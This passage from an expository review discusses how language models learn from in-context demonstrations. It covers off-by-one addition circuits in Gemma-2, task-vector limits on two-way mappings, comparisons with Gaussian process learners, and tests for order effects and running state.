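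Ye and colleagues propose that the model computes the ordinary sum at each "=", so after 1+1= it is ready to output 2. When the next token is 3 instead, the previous-token heads encode the difference at that token. At the final "=", the function-induction heads collect these differences from the demonstrations and write the extra 1. The consolidation heads then compare the ordinary sum, 6, with the off-by-one answer, 7.

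The model seems to add normally first and adjust the result late. The evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway through the layers to show which tokens score highest at that point. At the final "=", the scores for 6 and 7 follow similar curves in the ordinary and off-by-one runs until about layer 25, and the preference for 6 drops sharply only after layer 38.

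The previous-token heads affect the answer through the values of the function-induction heads. In terms of averaging, they change the signal that a head takes from a demonstration, not just the demonstration's weight. One function-induction head, in layer 25, is hard to fit into this account because it is in an earlier layer than every previous-token head in the circuit, so it can't use their output. Either it gets its information from heads the search missed, or it works differently.

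To find out what each function-induction head writes, the experimenters added its output while the model processed copying prompts such as 2=2, 3=, where the model would normally answer 3. They included three weaker heads of the same kind. If x is the model's normal answer, the strongest head, in layer 39, raised the score of x + 1. Another raised the scores of all digits above x, one lowered the score of x, and one lowered that of x − 1. Together, the nine outputs made x + 1 the favored answer. This result combines heads that each contribute a different part of the function, so it doesn't show whether the demonstrations contribute equally.

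The outputs of the previous-token heads are less clear. In a similar test, they raised the scores of both x + 1 and x − 1, but a record of "one too high" should not raise the score of x − 1. Ye and colleagues suspect that changing the task and averaging over demonstrations lost some information.

### Removing six heads restores ordinary addition

When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from the ordinary run, accuracy on sixteen-shot off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting these heads' outputs to zero, or to their average over ordinary prompts, had the same effect. Removing six random heads had little effect. Disabling the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely.

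These six heads are therefore necessary for the extra 1 but not for addition. The whole circuit is less complete than the ablation suggests. When only its 18 heads carried information from the off-by-one run, F was 0.56, 78% of the way from 7.17 to −1.26. F was still positive, so the circuit alone slightly favors the ordinary sum on average. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, which made the average favor the off-by-one answer.

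The researchers found all three groups of heads in Llama-3 and Llama-2, and a less clear version of the consolidation heads in Mistral. In Llama-3 8B, the function-induction heads are in layers 23 and 26, well above layers 13 and 15, where Hu and colleagues found the heads that carry k. This makes sense if the model has to compute the ordinary sum before adjusting it. In Llama-2, the function-induction heads are not among the top ten function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified, and together they have an effect closer to adding 2 than 1, which may explain the model's low accuracy.

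### The same heads shift letters and octal digits

Four other tasks also add an unexpected shift to something Gemma-2 can already do.

| Task | Ordinary answer | Shifted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 3+3=6 | 3+3=8 |
| Multiple choice, moved one letter | B | C |
| Caesar cipher, moved two letters | c→c | c→e |
| Addition in base 8 | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

Disabling the six heads greatly reduced accuracy in all four tasks and made the ordinary answer more common. In the two letter tasks, accuracy was still 12% on shifted multiple choice and 36% on the cipher, but disabling the three weaker heads as well lowered both to about zero. The heads' output also changes with the size of the shift. The layer-25 head, for example, mainly contributes shifts of two in either direction. The heads seem to convey how far the given answers are from the expected ones, even when the answers are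 letters.

Base-8 addition shows the limits of this mechanism, because the heads can supply a shift but the model mostly fails to learn when to apply it. The digits 8 and 9 don't exist in base 8, so a sum needs a correction only when its units add up to 8 or more. Otherwise, as in 60+16=76, the ordinary answer is already right. With 32 demonstrations, Gemma-2 kept the ordinary answer in 93% of the prompts that needed no correction. It got 14% right when only the units digit needed to change and 16% when both digits did. Its usual mistake was to make no correction.

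### A fixed or a running expectation

Whether a recorded error is evidence for the stateful view depends on what the model compares the given answer with. If it uses a fixed expectation, the ordinary sum of the two numbers in the demonstration, it can process each demonstration separately and average the gaps. If it uses a running expectation, the ordinary sum plus the shift it has learned so far, the gap in each demonstration depends on the earlier ones, so the computation is stateful.

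The table shows the gaps for five demonstrations, the last of which is an ordinary sum. The running expectations start from a shift of 0 and follow the error-driven update.

| Demonstration | 1+1=3 | 2+2=5 | 4+3=8 | 6+0=7 | 3+2=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expectation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running, rate 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.94 |
| Running, rate 1/t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the model uses a running expectation, the recorded gap should shrink once it has learned to add 1. No published result appears to settle whether the gap shrinks. Ye and colleagues did not test for this, and when they examined what the previous-token heads write, they averaged over the demonstrations, which would hide any trend. Their four-shot prompts are also too short for a good test, because the model may have learned only part of the shift by the fourth demonstration, and the gap would then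 still be sizable even with a running expectation.

The order of the layers suggests that the expectation is at least mostly fixed. The two function-induction heads in layer 39 contribute much of the extra 1, but the highest previous-token heads are in layer 38, so they read the "=" in a later demonstration before layer 39 has added its part there. Function-induction heads in layers 25, 32 and 36 could contribute earlier, so the expectation may still include some of the learned shift. This could happen more easily in Llama-3, because two of its three function-induction heads are in layer 23 and two of its previous-token heads are in layer 24.

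Fixed gaps also explain more easily why accuracy rises with longer prompts. If the final "=" gives every demonstration equal weight, fixed gaps of 1 average to 1 in a prompt of any length. Gaps that halve each time average to 0.47 after four demonstrations and 0.125 after sixteen, yet Gemma-2 does much better with sixteen. A running expectation could still explain the improvement if the heads gave most of their weight to the early demonstrations, or attended more to the demonstrations overall as the prompt grew.

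However, the patching results don't fit the simplest fixed account, in which the previous-token heads only copy the draft from "=" to the answer. The ordinary and off-by-one prompts contain the same sums, so the model's vectors are identical in both runs until the first given answer. A head that only copied the draft would therefore have the same output at that answer in both runs. If all later drafts were also just ordinary sums, its output would be the same at every later answer too, and replacing it wouldn't change the model's answer, but replacing these heads' outputs does. Either the heads respond to the given answer, for instance by attending more to "=" when that answer doesn't match the draft, or the later drafts already contain information from earlier demonstrations, or both. Only the second explanation requires a running expectation.

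A few findings suggest that such information does reach later demonstrations, though none shows that it is a learned shift. In Gemma-2, a head in layer 37 attends from each "=" to the earlier ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that it retrieves the result of the earlier consolidation, but it can't read the output of the consolidation heads, which are in later layers (40 and 41). In Llama-2, one previous-token head attends to the "=" of the preceding demonstration rather than that of the current one. For word tasks in the smaller Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues also found that information reaches a demonstration especially from the one just before it.

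A direct test could use the last column of the table. After many off-by-one demonstrations, the experimenter would insert an ordinary sum, such as 3+2=5, and compare the previous-token heads' outputs at the 5 with their outputs for the same sum after ordinary demonstrations. Under a fixed expectation, the model records no gap in either prompt. Under a running expectation, the off-by-one prompt should produce a signal for "one too low", and patching that signal into another prompt should lower the model's answer.

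### Other kinds of error signal

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that language models internally represent how unlikely the latest token was under their own earlier predictions, and that this representation influences how certain they are about what comes next. Those predictions can draw on all the preceding text, so they act as a running expectation. But learning off-by-one addition requires the direction of the error as well as its size. After 1+1=, the answers 1 and 3 could be equally surprising, although one calls for subtracting 1 and the other for adding it.

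*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) reports behavioral evidence from four binary classification datasets. The experimenters added different demonstrations to a fixed set and measured how surprising each one was and how the model's general preference for the positive class changed. Surprise, counted as positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones, correlated positively with the change in preference. The signs alone could produce much of this correlation, if positive examples raise the preference and negative ones lower it. Among positive examples, though, greater surprise went with a larger shift toward the positive class, as error-driven learning predicts. But because the earlier demonstrations stayed the same, the test doesn't show whether changing them would alter the effect of a given new one.

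In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) could read both the correct sum and the model's predicted answer from its internal vectors during three-digit addition, even when the two differed. In off-by-one addition, a model might likewise represent both 6 and 7 at a later "=", so finding the ordinary sum there would not be enough to show that the model's expectation is fixed. An experiment has to establish which of the two the previous-token heads use.

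Models can also detect some arithmetic errors without computing the expected sum. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes heads that check whether the result of a calculation matches the number in the final answer. The models had great difficulty detecting an error when the same wrong number appeared in both places. This comparison can't explain off-by-one addition, because the prompt doesn't contain the ordinary sum and the model has to compute it.

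### When the demonstration is ordinary arithmetic

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied demonstrations in which the given answer is the expected one. A typical prompt was "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =", and other prompts used subtraction or multiplication. The single demonstration raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1% in Pythia-12B and from 30.0% to 76.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested on larger numbers. They also studied OPT-6.7B and MPT-7B.

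For patching, the experimenters kept only problems that a model solved with the demonstration but failed without it. They inserted vectors from the prompt with the demonstration into the prompt without it and measured how far the scores moved toward the correct answer. The effects were strongest at the demonstration's result in the early layers (up to the middle layers in Llama) and at the final "=" in later layers. In add-k and off-by-one addition, the model's signals also come mainly from the answer tokens.

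The experimenters then altered the demonstration in several ways. These are the accuracies for Pythia-12B, which start at 100% because of how they chose the problems.

| Demonstration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered: 1+3+4=8 | 100% |
| Random words or symbols in place of the operands | 69.4% |
| Wrong result: 15 | 37.4% |
| Right result in the wrong format: "eight" | 30.6% |
| Wrong result in the wrong format: "fifteen" | 29.2% |
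| Random symbol as the result | 0% |

Polyakov and colleagues conclude that consistent format matters more than correct arithmetic. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, since 37.4% and 30.6% are close. The choice of problems also exaggerates the drops. The test used only problems the model had solved with one particular demonstration, so even another correct demonstration in the same format would probably score below 100%. A demonstration with a wrong result could also lower accuracy by teaching the model a wrong rule, which is the effect off-by-one prompts rely on.

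Further evidence comes from function vectors that the experimenters averaged over several operations. In Pythia, such a vector raised accuracy on numerals from 48.6% to 64.3%, the same accuracy as with a full demonstration. In Llama, accuracy reached 55.0% with the vector and 76.7% with the demonstration. An averaged vector is unlikely to specify one operation, so it probably conveys the format of the answer. For Llama, that leaves a good part of the demonstration's benefit unexplained.

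Polyakov and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't use the demonstration's arithmetic. With the logit lens, they found Pythia's sums for the demonstration mainly at the demonstration's "=" and only in late layers, after information from the result had moved to the final "=". The logit lens can miss a sum stored in another form, such as the circular codes Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Still, the timing is compatible with the off-by-one circuit in Gemma-2, whose previous-token heads are all in the upper third of the layers, where the computed sum would be available. A model may compute the sum in every demonstration but need it only when the given answer differs from it.

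These experiments trace how information gets from a demonstration to the query. Because each prompt contains only one demonstration, they can't show whether a model would use the first demonstration when processing a second. Pythia-12B would be a poor model for testing this, because its accuracy didn't improve with more than one demonstration.

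## Functions that an average cannot carry, and the effect of order

In off-by-one addition, as in add-k, a model can treat every query the same way, so one pooled estimate of the rule is enough. In other tasks, the right treatment depends on the query. For example, after a→A, B→b and c→C, the answer to D is d, but the answer to d is D. A model that only averaged its demonstrations into one estimate should fail at such tasks, so they help measure how much of few-shot behavior averaging can explain.

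### One blended demonstration

The linear combination conjecture, from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, is an unusually precise version of the averaging view. Under this conjecture, an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration that the model forms as a weighted sum of the original ones.

Its theoretical support is a theorem about simplified transformers with linear attention. The task is regression with y = Wx, where x and y are lists of d numbers and W is a hidden matrix. Each demonstration consists of three tokens: xᵢ, an arrow initialized to all zeros, and yᵢ. Demonstrations can attend to later ones, unlike in a language model. For weights restricted to a certain form, the theorem gives settings that make the gradient of the training loss zero or arbitrarily close to zero. Training could therefore converge to these settings, although the theorem doesn't show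 that it must.

At these settings, the first layer joins each xᵢ to its yᵢ. It also writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at each arrow, which up to constants is

x̄ = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ

The weights βᵢ depend only on position, so this is plain averaging. The researchers trained small linear models, whose weights ended up close to the predicted structure.

Injecting the last arrow's vector into a prompt that contains only the query q amounts to giving the model one demonstration, x̄→ȳ. Leaving out constants, one attention layer then predicts

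with the full prompt: ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

with the vector alone: ŷ = ȳ(x̄·q)

With the vector alone, the model's estimate of W is the rank-one matrix ȳx̄ᵀ. Every prediction is therefore a multiple of ȳ, and the query determines only the size and sign of that multiple.

As an example of what this rules out, let a = (1, 0) and A = (0, 1), and take the two demonstrations a→A and A→a. With the full prompt, the query a correctly gives A·1 + a·0 = A, and the query A correctly gives a. If the model averages the demonstrations with equal weights, x̄ and ȳ are both (½, ½), so both queries give (¼, ¼), a tie between a and A.

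The paper proves that a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors exactly only if they are equal or opposite. If the model only has to rank the right letter first, a rank-one matrix can swap one pair of letters, but no more. With weights of 1 and −1, the blend is x̄ = (1, −1) and ȳ = (−1, 1). The query a then gives (−1, 1), which favors A, and the query A gives (1, −1), which favors a. If b and B are added to the task, ȳ has four entries, and any query ranks first the letter with either the highest or the lowest entry, so at most two of the four queries can get the right answer.

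A model that blends the demonstrations before comparing them with the query fails on the two-way mapping, but not every kind of averaging does, because the full-prompt formula is itself a selective average.

### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

The researchers tested the prediction on bijection tasks, which combine a mapping with its reverse in one prompt. The table gives accuracy for Llama-7B, an open model from early 2023, with ten demonstrations. Each cell lists accuracy with the full prompt first, then accuracy with the injected task vector.

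| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase–uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English–Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present–gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present–past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Singular–plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

Three further tasks, two of them translation, gave similar results. In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but in the wrong case about half the time. It did much better on copying letters (0.98, against 1.00 for the full prompt) and on antonyms (0.73 against 0.83). The paper uses the proof to explain these exceptions, treating a copied letter as an equal vector and an antonym as an opposite one. A simpler explanation is that "copy" and "give the opposite" are the same instruction in both directions,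 so the vector doesn't have to encode when to apply each direction.

The rank-one formula explains these failures better than it explains the successes. Taken literally, it would also rule out the one-way mapping from lowercase to uppercase, because 26 different capitals can't all be multiples of one vector. Yet the injected vector scores 0.91 on that task. Llama probably takes the letter from the query and its knowledge of the alphabet from its trained weights, and uses the vector only to select the operation. On this reading, the vector fails at two-way tasks because it pushes every query toward the same operation.

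The model also does poorly with the full prompt. On present and past tense, its accuracy is 0.98 and 0.99 when the two directions are prompted separately, but falls to 0.52 when both are in the prompt. If the queries were evenly split, the model could get about that score by always applying one direction. So for some tasks, even the intact model may combine the demonstrations too coarsely.

It is unclear how literally to take "a single demonstration", because the vector blends ten demonstrations and evidently often works better than a typical one of them. In the small linear models, the vector did about as well as one real demonstration. In Llama-13B, the vector alone scored 86.2% on algorithmic tasks and 85.2% on linguistic ones, compared with 73.7% and 56.2% for one real demonstration. On factual tasks, the two were almost equal.

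Injecting several vectors helps a little. With four demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% on the two-way tasks without a vector, 70.4% with one vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with a different vector at every arrow. But each vector came from its own set of demonstrations, so the gain may come from the extra demonstrations.

### A limit on vectors, not on the whole model

An intact model keeps keys and values for every demonstration, rather than a single vector, and its heads can compare each demonstration with the query. Even a single pooled summary could in principle handle the two-way task if the model encoded each pair nonlinearly before averaging. In the design of Wakayama and Suzuki, the encoder could use one slot for lower-to-upper pairs and another for upper-to-lower pairs. The average would show that both operations are in use, and the decoder could choose between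 them based on the query. The failure of an injected vector is therefore not evidence that the model needs state.

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how much accuracy is lost when every query gets the same vector. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 256 unlabeled queries, with and without 30 demonstrations, and recorded how the demonstrations changed the last token's final state. They then predicted this change for new queries in three ways and added each prediction to the state from a run without demonstrations. The accuracies are averages over eight classification datasets.

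| Change added to the final state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| The same vector for every query | 55.7% |
| A linear function of the query's own state | 75.2% |
| A two-layer network applied to the query's own state | 77.7% |
| None, but with the 30 demonstrations in the prompt | 82.7% |

A fixed vector does worse here than no vector, but a linear function of the query's state recovers more than half of the demonstrations' benefit. This function is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and its rank is not limited to one.

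However, the comparison exaggerates the weakness of fixed vectors, because Kwon and colleagues add the vector after the last layer, where the state already determines the answer. A fixed vector added there can only make certain labels more likely for every query. If the vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers can combine it with the query. The mid-layer method of Hendel and colleagues scored 70.8% in the same experiments. The gap between that and 75.2% is a fairer estimate of what query dependence adds, though the two methods also differ in other ways. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same concern by generating a new vector for each query.

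### One vector for a numerical function

Regression shows that there is a difficulty besides rank. If the output is a single number, the hidden rule y = w·x has one row of weights, so its matrix has rank one. For six-dimensional inputs, six numbers specify the rule completely, and a vector of several thousand numbers can easily hold them.

Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B still do poorly on this task. Kwon and colleagues gave the model 30 demonstrations of a linear rule, written out as text. The squared error was 3.97 with the full prompt, between 5.23 and 5.97 with four kinds of fixed task vector, and 5.13 with their own query-dependent method. Given how they drew the inputs and weights, always answering 0 would have an expected error of 6. The full prompt thus removes only about a third of that error, although 30 exact demonstrations determine the rule, and the vectors remove between almost none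 and 15%. On a nonlinear task, the same calculation gives an expected error of 3 for always answering 0, which is better than the full prompt's 3.33. The model therefore learned little from the full prompt on either task that the vectors could preserve.

Models trained on regression are more informative, because they can do the task. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on six-dimensional linear rules. They took the vector at a demonstration's output and injected it at a placeholder token in a prompt containing only the query. The squared error was about 0.25, somewhat higher than with the full prompt but well below the 1.2 or so for random prediction. When they added a training objective that rewarded the model for answering from the vector alone, the vector did about as well as a prompt with many demonstrations.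 A single vector can therefore hold such a function, but ordinary training doesn't reliably put all the information in one vector. In deeper models, the vectors became less distinct. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models may approximate the least-squares solution directly instead of relying on an estimate they computed earlier.

In one second-layer head of the three-layer model, each output token attends to itself and to the output of the previous pair. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model updating its information about the task as it reads. The pattern is consistent with a running estimate, but it doesn't show what information the head transfers or whether the model's answer depends on that head. Three layers are also too few to pass an estimate pair by pair through all 63 demonstrations in the longest prompts.

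Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, tested whether adding a task vector could reduce a transformer's error on prompts longer than those it was trained on. They used a 12-layer model that other researchers had trained on regression prompts up to a fixed length. In longer prompts, the model has to use position encodings that it never trained on, and its error rises. A function vector helped somewhat with linear rules, and another vector method made the errors worse. They then used gradient descent to learn a weight for each of the model's 96 heads, and added a separate weighted sum of head outputs in each layer. This kept the error close to its level at the trained length.

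The successful method still adds up head outputs, so its success is not evidence against averaging. It suggests that information about the rule is spread over many heads and layers, and that a vector inserted at one layer misses some of it. The demonstrations also remain in the prompt during the test, so the added vectors may partly repair the model's ability to use the demonstrations rather than substitute for them.

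### How error falls with more demonstrations

Learning curves provide evidence about the whole model without requiring researchers to extract anything from it. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy demonstrations of a random function and asked for its value at a new input. The functions had one to four inputs, were smooth or jagged, and varied over short or long distances. The researchers drew 200 functions for each type and number of inputs.

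The models' errors were compared with those of two reference learners. The nearest-neighbor rule returns the output of the demonstration whose input is closest to the query. Gaussian process regression uses the demonstrations and an assumption about how similar a function's values are at nearby inputs to compute the most plausible value at the query. As demonstrations accumulated, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbor rule. The two larger models did better than the smallest and did not differ significantly from each other.

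The Gaussian process prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs:

ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k

The vector k holds the similarity of each demonstrated input to the query, the matrix K holds the similarities among the demonstrated inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. Because of K, each weight depends on the other demonstrations, which makes this reweighted averaging. Suppose two demonstrations share the input 0, a third has the input 2, and the query is 1. Let the similarity be 1 for identical inputs, 0.6 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2, with σ² = 0.1. The two demonstrations at 0 get weights of 0.24 each and the one at 2 gets 0.46, because the repeated input adds little. Selective averaging by similarity to the query would weight all three equally, since each is at distance 1 from the query.

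The Gaussian process fits better than the other reference, and it reweights the demonstrations but ignores their order. But a good match in errors is weak evidence about the method the model uses internally, and neither reference is a selective average over all the demonstrations. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that reweighting explains why Qwen comes close to the Gaussian process.

The nearest-neighbor rule may also be easy to beat. Akata and colleagues give a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With those values, always answering 0 has an average error of about 0.036, and the nearest-neighbor rule does no better, even when its neighbor has the same input. Elsewhere they describe the range of outputs as about 1, which suggests that the functions varied much more, so the stated variance may be wrong. The Gaussian process isn't a strict lower limit on error, because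 the models beat it on some fast-varying functions after a few demonstrations.

Akata and colleagues also asked which assumption about smoothness best explains the language models' predictions. The roughest assumption they tried fit best for functions of one input, and the smoothest fit best for functions of three or four inputs. They caution that rough assumptions allow a wider range of predictions and so tend to fit any set of predictions better. When they ran the same analysis on predictions from a Gaussian process that assumed smoothness, a rough assumption again fit best. Correcting for this made the smoother assumptions fit the language models' predictions better in some cases.

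In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) report that a model's predictions similarly approach those of an ideal learner as it sees more examples. Qwen2.5-7B read pairs of numbers that followed a noisy linear rule and predicted the next digit. Its expected value for that digit correlated with that of exact Bayesian regression at 0.935 after 25 pairs and 0.988 after 100.

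### Does order matter when it should not?

The ideal learners in these comparisons give the same answer for any order of the demonstrations, but language models often don't, as Zhang and colleagues found with film reviews.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* uses a drug trial as an example of exchangeable data. Halfway through a trial with 100 patients, a company asks a language model to fill in the remaining 50 results. The patients' order carries no information, so it shouldn't matter whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

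In experiments with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers found that violations of the martingale property depended on how many of its own samples a model added to the data. The model's average prediction stayed the same over short runs of samples but drifted over longer ones. Because this drift arises while the model adds its own data, it doesn't measure how much the order of given demonstrations changes an answer.

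Chlon and colleagues put a price on such violations. They compare a model's probabilities with the ideal ones by the extra bits that it would take, on average, to record the next symbol. This cost splits exactly into two parts:

average cost of one order = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of using one order

The averaged prediction is the mean of the model's probabilities over all orders. Suppose the ideal probability of a 1 is 0.5, and the model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.4 for the other. The averaged prediction is then 0.5 and has no excess loss, but the prediction for each order has an excess loss of 0.029 bits, all of which comes from sensitivity to order.

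For random sequences of 256 zeros and ones, the total cost was 0.020 bits per symbol in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits in the 14-billion-parameter version. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Order can account for at most these amounts. Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how far predictions for different orders can differ at a given cost. At 0.020 bits, the limit still allows a root-mean-square difference of up to 17 percentage points between two random orders. Long runs of digits are also easier than a handful of ambiguous demonstrations, and these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about short prompts or the strongest models of 2026.

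Training can reduce order effects. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out, and the order of earlier trials carries no information about the current choice. The researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction, and the fine-tuned models' probabilities hardly changed. In another experiment, where each trial follows from the previous response, order did matter, as it should. The odd-one-out result is weak evidence about how models combine examples, because a model that ignored the earlier trials would also be unaffected by their order.

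Sensitivity to order is sometimes appropriate. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the best predictor may depend on order when the rule drifts within a prompt, or when someone chooses each input based on earlier results. Ordinary text often drifts in this way, which could lead a model trained on it to give recent material more weight.

### Telling position weights from state

Averaging can produce order effects by itself if the weights depend on position. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives one reason to expect such weights. If training randomly drops tokens and later positions can't influence earlier ones, the best weights in the linear model decline from the latest demonstration to the earliest. When the researchers altered one demonstration at a time in a language model's prompt, the changes in the task vector followed the same trend. Chlon and colleagues trace the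 order effects they found to the position encoding, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out a running state. A model that passes an estimate from pair to pair also needs position information to find the previous pair.

The pattern of answers over all the orders says more than the size of the order effect. Let S(ABC) be the pooled estimate when the demonstrations A, B and C appear in that order. If each signal depends only on its own pair and each weight only on position, then

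S(ABC) + S(BCA) + S(CAB) = S(ACB) + S(CBA) + S(BAC)

The two sides are equal because each puts every demonstration in every position exactly once. Some stateful computations break this equality. One is the error-driven update that Ding and colleagues derived for deep linear models. With the demonstrations (1, 0)→1, (1, 1)→3 and (0, 1)→2, the estimated weights add up to (4, 6) on the left and (3, 6.5) on the right.

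This test can pass a stateful method and fail a stateless one. In add-k, a stateful update at a fixed rate passes because it gives the same final estimate as a position-weighted sum. Reweighted averaging is stateless but can fail. Selective averaging with softmax can also fail, because softmax divides the scores by a total that changes with the order. An experimenter who sees only answers has another problem, since the probability of an answer isn't generally proportional to the pooled estimate.

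Separating position weights from exchange between demonstrations requires the kind of intervention that Bakalova and colleagues used. An experimenter could reorder the demonstrations first with the links between them intact, then with the links cut. Any order effect that survives the cut must come from position weights or from the way the final token reads the signals. If the effect disappears, it depended on information passing between demonstrations. The attention measurements in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* suggest that exchange may also reduce order effects, at least for ordinary word tasks, where it evened out a preference for later demonstrations. In that case, cutting the links may make the order effect larger.

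To detect state specifically, the experimenter has to change what the earlier demonstrations show and check whether a later signal changes, as in the add-k test with a misread first pair. Shuffling the earlier pairs is not enough, because it would leave a running mean of those pairs unchanged.
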